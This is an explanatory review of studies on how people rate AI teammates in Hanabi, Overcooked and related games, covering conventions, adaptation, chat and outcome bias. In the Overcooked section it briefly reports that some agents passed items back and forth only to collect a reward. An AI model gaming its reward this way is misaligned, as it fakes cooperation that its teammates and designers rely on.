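*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) reports the experiment that MIT's article describes. Twenty-nine people each played three games with SmartBot, a rule-based agent, and three with an agent trained by other-play, a method meant to help agents play with strangers. Scores with the two agents did not differ significantly (p = .71), but players preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, understood it better and considered it the better Hanabi player.

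A study of 29 people could easily miss a difference in skill, but the results of three players suggest that skill was not the main problem. Each of them reached 24 points in a game with the learned agent. Their totals over three games were 57, 68 and 70 with that agent, compared with 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. Yet all three preferred SmartBot as strongly as the scale allowed.

The 19 more experienced players rated the learned agent much lower than the 10 novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Missing conventions could explain this, since experienced players have firmer expectations about what a hint means. One participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". Siu and colleagues also note that some other-play agents use a colour hint to mean "discard your fifth card", which a person would be very unlikely to guess. But experienced players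 may also be better at noticing erratic moves, so the study doesn't show whether the gap comes from missing conventions or unpredictability.

The same research group's 2025 study, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, is larger, and its results are more favourable to learned agents. Each of its 241 participants played four games with each of two agents from a pool of eight. Participants did not know which agents they were playing with, and the first game with each agent was practice.

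Three of the eight agents used off-belief learning, which controls how an agent interprets its partner's past actions. At the first level, the agent assumes its partner acted at random, so it infers little from a hint beyond the hint's literal content. At the second level, it assumes its partner is a first-level agent, and so on. These agents received some of the highest teamwork ratings, so people don't dislike agents simply because they are learned.

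Participants gave SmartBot and the other-play agent similar teamwork ratings this time. The result may differ from 2021 because most of the earlier participants considered themselves experienced players. The novices in that earlier group had also rated the two agents about the same.

The study then checked which measurements best predicted the teamwork rating. Apart from the score with the person, all the measurements in this table come from games between agents. The figures leave out an agent that moved at random, because it was so unlike the others:

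| Measurement | Correlation with teamwork rating |
|---|---|
| How closely an agent's action is linked to its partner's next action | 0.33 (for a curved relationship) |
| Variety of the agent's actions | 0.30 |
| Score with separately trained versions of itself | 0.23 (learned agents only) |
| Score with the person | 0.20 |
| Score with copies of itself | 0.17 |
| Score with unrelated agents | 0.05 (not significant) |

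A correlation of 0.20 means that the score with the person explains only about 4% of the variation in ratings. Including the random agent raises the correlation to 0.35, which still explains only about 12%. Without the random agent, the first three measurements in the table predict ratings slightly better than the score with the person, but this doesn't show that they affect ratings. Each agent has only one value for variety, for example, and seven agents are too few to tell whether players liked variety or something else that the more varied agents had in common.

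Players could also click a button whenever a partner's move seemed questionable. Of the agent's plays that they flagged, 43% were cards that the available information already showed to be unplayable. Of the discards they flagged, 13% were cards that the agent should have known were playable. Players therefore don't seem to mind variety, but they do notice moves that make no sense. Such moves are both unskilful and surprising, so the clicks don't show which quality bothers people more.

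Researchers could measure predictability by asking players to guess a partner's next move. If players guessed 60% of a person's moves correctly but only 40% of an agent's, unpredictability would be a plausible cause of the gap. Players might also value control more than predictability. In *Controllable Complementarity* (2025), people playing Overcooked preferred a partner whose behaviour they could set, but the evidence that they used the settings to make the partner more predictable was mixed.

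Neither Hanabi study had a human partner, so neither measured a rating gap. Attig and colleagues measured one, but their learned agent had trained with only one partner.

### What a hint conveys beyond its literal meaning

*The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) presents a way to detect the extra meaning in players' actions. The method compares how often the cards people play actually fail with how often they should fail if players know only the literal meaning of the hints and what they can see.

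Suppose a player knows from hints that a card is red or blue and has a rank from 2 to 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack has reached 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 is playable. After ruling out the visible cards, the player has eight possibilities left: one each of the red 2, 3, 4 and 5, one blue 2, two blue 4s and one blue 5. Three of the eight are playable, so the literal probability of failure is 5/8, or 62.5%.

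If players in this position fail only 10% of the time, they must be getting information from somewhere else. They may have noticed that their partner chose to point out this card now, when a different hint was available. The measure is:

convention gap = average literal probability of failure − actual failure rate

In this example, the convention gap is 62.5 − 10 = 52.5 percentage points. Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero over many games under three conditions: the shuffle is fair, players use only what they have seen and heard in the game, and partners' choices reveal nothing beyond their literal content. In about two million simulated plays that met these conditions, the gap was −0.01 points.

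They applied the measure to three sets of two-player games. The failure rates for people with an AI partner cover only the cards that the people played:

| | Two people | A person and an AI | Two AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 425 | 2,040 | 4,900 |
| Mean score, counting every card played successfully | 20.3 | 12.1 | 11.7 |
| Mean score, with zero for losing all three lives | 18.5 | 7.2 | 10.7 |
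| Literal probability of failure | 31.4% | 39.1% | 8.0% |
| Actual failure rate | 5.3% | 22.7% | 8.6% |
| Convention gap, in percentage points | 26.2 | 16.4 | −0.6 |

Human pairs took risks that would have been reckless if they had relied only on the literal meaning of hints, yet they rarely made a mistake. The AI pairs mostly played cards that were certain to succeed, so they gained nothing from inferring what hints implied.

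Different people played the two sets of games, so the 8.2-point difference between the first two mean scores is not a proper score gap. The human pairs came from hanab.live, a website whose community publishes its own conventions. The people with AI partners took part in a 2017 experiment, and two of the 228 participants made more than half of the plays. Some of the difference probably reflects the players' experience.

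A comparison within the 2017 experiment is more convincing. The program randomly chose one of three AI partners, Outer, Intentional or Full, for each game. Outer gives hints that add new information. Intentional chooses hints to prompt a specific action from the person. Full does the same and also interprets the person's hints as instructions.

| AI partner | Literal probability of failure | Actual failure rate | Convention gap |
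|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | 24.1 |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | 20.2 |
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | 6.2 |

People took similar risks with all three partners but failed about twice as often with Outer. All 22 people who had played at least three games with both Full and Outer had a larger convention gap with Full, so the difference does not come from better players getting the better partner.

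Outer's hints ruled out slightly more possibilities across the whole hand than the others'. But when people played a card immediately after one of its hints, the play failed 31% of the time, compared with about 8% after hints from Full and Intentional. People apparently took a hint as a suggestion to play the card, but Outer's hints often didn't mean that.

People's assumptions could also make them do worse than expected from the literal information alone. When people with an AI partner played a card that no hint had pointed to, they failed 84% of the time, compared with an expected 72%. Human pairs failed on only 22% of such plays, compared with an expected 69%. Perhaps people were relying on habits that work with human partners. These plays made up only about 5% of each set.

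All the agents in these comparisons are rule-based, including the seven that played with one another, so learning can't explain why people did worse with AI partners here. An agent with hand-written rules can lack human conventions, as a learned agent can. The three partners from 2017 show how much the choice of rules matters.

Learned agents appear only in a separate test of off-belief learning. When paired with copies of themselves, first-level agents had a convention gap of 1.6 points and fifth-level agents had a gap of 21.7 points, not far below that of human pairs. Learned agents can therefore infer a lot from each other's actions, but this doesn't show that people would infer the same things. The good ratings for off-belief agents in the 2025 study suggest that people can at least make sense of their play.

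A convention gap doesn't prove that two players share a convention. A partner who tends to point out playable cards also produces one, even if the other player has never thought about why. Fukushima and colleagues analysed moves, not ratings. To connect missing conventions to a rating gap, researchers would need to collect moves and ratings from the same players and test whether a guide to the agent's hints improves the agent's ratings.

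### Agents that leave room for their partner

Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, tested adaptation more directly. In their game, a person and an agent share a score and collect moving targets worth different numbers of points. The person clicks on a target, and the program steers towards it. If both players chase the same target, one of them wastes the trip.

The five agents all used the same rule-based planner, which looks up to three targets ahead, but differed in how they adjusted to the person. Each of the 287 participants played with two agents, once with up to 5 targets on screen and once with up to 15, and chose a favourite each time:

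| Agent | What it does | Chosen with 5 targets | Chosen with 15 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Ignores the person's clicks | 20% | 23% |
| Omit | Avoids targets the person is about to collect | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | Like Omit, but stays in the other half of the area | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | Like Omit, but pauses before choosing a new target | 50% | 54% |
| Bottom-Feeder | Like Omit, but goes for the least valuable targets | 67% | 44% |

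Comparing Ignorant with Omit is most informative because they differ in only one respect. Among people who had played with both, 82% preferred Omit when there were 5 targets and 71% when there were 15. Team scores were similar with the two agents, so better results don't explain the preference. Ignorant collected the most points itself, but people scored least when they played with it.

Mayer and colleagues found that people tended to choose the agent whose score was closer to their own, and concluded that players want to make a meaningful contribution. With 5 targets, people also disliked agents that took targets they were already pursuing. Similar scores can't fully explain these preferences. The pause in Delay was meant to bring the agent's performance closer to the person's, yet 77% of those who compared it with Omit preferred Omit when there were few targets. Only about 29 people compared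 each pair of agents, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but players seem to prefer a partner who keeps out of their way to one who slows down.

This is good evidence that responding to a partner improves ratings, but the study tested an easy form of adaptation, because the program sent the agents the target that the person had clicked. In Overcooked, an agent has to work out from a cook's movements whether the cook is going for an onion or a dish. The study also had no human partner for comparison, so it can't show whether Omit is more or less considerate than a typical person.

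### Would it help if the agent could talk?

A human partner can apologise for a mistake or explain a plan. If the agent can do neither, part of the rating gap may come from its inability to communicate rather than from how it plays. In the three-player kitchen game, Sheng and Paleja banned talking, and players still trusted the agents less than their human teammate, although most of the human pairs could see each other.

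To measure the effect of the channel, researchers need games with and without chat for both human partners and agents:

effect of chat on the gap = (human rating − agent rating with chat) − (human rating − agent rating without chat)

If the gap is 1.5 points with chat and 0.5 without it, chat adds 1 point to the gap. This calculation needs all four conditions, and *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) tested only three. In its repeated prisoner's dilemma, which is not fully cooperative, chat increased cooperation with an AI by about 36 percentage points. With chat, people cooperated about as much with the AI as with a person. But the study had no pairs of people play without chat, so it can't show whether chat increases cooperation more with an AI or with a person.

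Giving the agent a chat window does not always help. In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), 68 people played a game based on Overcooked with a language-model agent. The group in which both partners could send messages had the worst team results, and people relied more on the agent's actions than on its messages. Reading and writing messages takes time away from cooking. Chat may be more useful in a turn-based game, or before play starts.

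### Do winners rate their partner more highly?

People may rate a partner higher simply because they won. Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, studied this in hand-and-brain chess, where one partner chooses the type of piece to move and the other chooses the move. Twenty-one chess players each teamed up with an AI against a computer opponent and chose their role each turn.

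On a scale from 0 to 6, the 13 winners rated their trust in their AI teammate at 3.36 on average, and the eight who lost or drew rated it at 2.44. The 0.92-point difference was not statistically significant (p = .117, 95% confidence interval −0.25 to 2.10). Winners also gave higher ratings for cohesion, alignment and satisfaction. Only the difference in cohesion was significant (p = .025), and it would not be after a correction for testing four scales.

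Even a solid difference in ratings would not prove that winning raises trust, because an AI that happened to play well in one game could have both helped the player win and earned a better rating. The interviews suggest that individual moves mattered. One player began restricting the AI's choices after an early move lost a knight, and another suspected the AI of making bad moves on purpose.

The AI, Maia, learned to predict human moves and makes human-like mistakes, so it is a kind of human proxy. It still received only middling trust ratings, with an overall average of 3. Nargund and colleagues did not include a human teammate, so it is unclear whether a person of the same strength would have been rated higher. Players also knew that their partner was an AI.

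If winning does affect ratings, researchers can estimate how much it contributes to a gap:

contribution of the outcome = (win rate with a person − win rate with the agent) × effect of winning on the rating

If teams win 70% of games with a person and 50% with the agent, and winning adds 0.92 points to the rating, the outcome contributes 0.2 × 0.92 ≈ 0.18 points to the gap. At the top of the confidence interval, 2.10, it would contribute about 0.4. The outcome could explain a small rating gap but probably not a large one. The effect also appears modest in the 2025 Hanabi study, where, excluding the random agent, a game score five points higher went with a rating only about one point higher on a 35-point scale.

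Comparing ratings only after games with the same result can be misleading. Teams with a weak partner tend to win when the game is easy or the other player makes up for the partner's mistakes, so their wins are not comparable with those of teams with a good partner. In Hanabi, researchers can avoid this problem by dealing the same mix of easy and hard decks to teams with human partners and teams with agents.

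### When cooperation is felt but not recorded

An agent that earns the same rating as a person may still not be cooperating. *Who is Helping Whom?* checked players' impressions against a record of their actions. The researchers recruited 36 students, including five for a pilot, to play Overcooked with four types of learned agent. They used two layouts, Forced Coordination, where players have to pass each other items, and Counter Circuit, where each player can make soup alone.

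The study measures cooperation through interdependence, which occurs when one player's action makes a teammate's later action possible. For example, a player who puts an onion on the counter makes it possible for a teammate to pick it up. An interdependence is constructive if the item ends up in a delivered soup and the players have not just passed it back and forth. The second condition excludes handoffs like those some of Sheng and Paleja's agents made just to collect a reward.

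Putting an onion on the counter counts as an attempt to cooperate, and the agent ignores the attempt if it never uses the onion. The ranges cover the four types of agent:

| | Forced Coordination | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Average constructive interdependencies per round | 7.1 to 12.1 | 0.9 to 1.9 |
| Share of people's attempts that the agent ignored | 37% to 41% | 70% to 98% |
| Correlation between score and constructive interdependence | 0.81 | 0.19 |

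A good score requires cooperation in Forced Coordination, but in Counter Circuit a team can score well while each player ignores the other.

People nevertheless leaned towards saying that the agents in Counter Circuit cooperated. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave an average of 3.33 to the statement that their partner had responded to their attempts to work together, and 3.31 to the statement that it had tried to work with them. Both averages are only slightly above the neutral midpoint of 3. The differences are statistically significant, but the test treated 169 answers as independent although each person gave several. Players also rated the agents as more responsive in Forced Coordination, so their ratings partly followed what happened. There is still a mismatch, but it is smaller than if people had strongly praised agents that ignored them.

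The record of actions counts only cooperation that involves passing items, so it misses two cooks who cooperate well by using different pots and staying out of each other's way. The Divide agent in Mayer and colleagues' game worked in much the same way, and people liked it. A player may also put an onion down just to free their hands, and an agent that leaves it there hasn't ignored anything.

A rating gap of zero can have several causes. The human partner and the agent may both have cooperated well. Both may have worked alone without getting in the players' way, which the players found pleasant enough. Or the players may have adapted to the agent so well that they didn't notice how little it adapted to them, in which case the rating reflects their own effort.

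To tell these apart, researchers need a human baseline for the actions as well as for the ratings. *Who is Helping Whom?* did not include human pairs, so we don't know how often a person would have ignored the same onions. If strangers also leave 70% of them on the counter, the best agent is no worse than a person in this respect. If strangers leave only 20%, the agents fall short of people in a way the ratings don't reflect.

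When a scripted partner kept putting onions on the counter in Counter Circuit, the four types of agent ignored 76% to 100% of them. The partner's strategy never changed, so inconsistent human play can't explain the agents' failure to respond. The researchers also trained new agents with a bonus for constructive interdependence. These agents passed more useful items without scoring noticeably lower in training, but the researchers did not test whether people liked them better. Having people play with and rate agents trained with and without the bonus would show whether more cooperation improves ratings.

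In a three-player game with two humans and an agent, researchers can use the human partner's actions as a baseline for the agent's. Suppose Ana plays with Ben and an agent and puts 20 onions on the counter. If Ben uses 12 and the agent uses 2, Ben seems to have been much more responsive, though he may also have been standing closer to the onions. Changing the players' positions between games would help separate the two explanations. If the difference remained and Ana still rated Ben and the agent equally, her ratings would be missing a difference in cooperation that shows in their actions.
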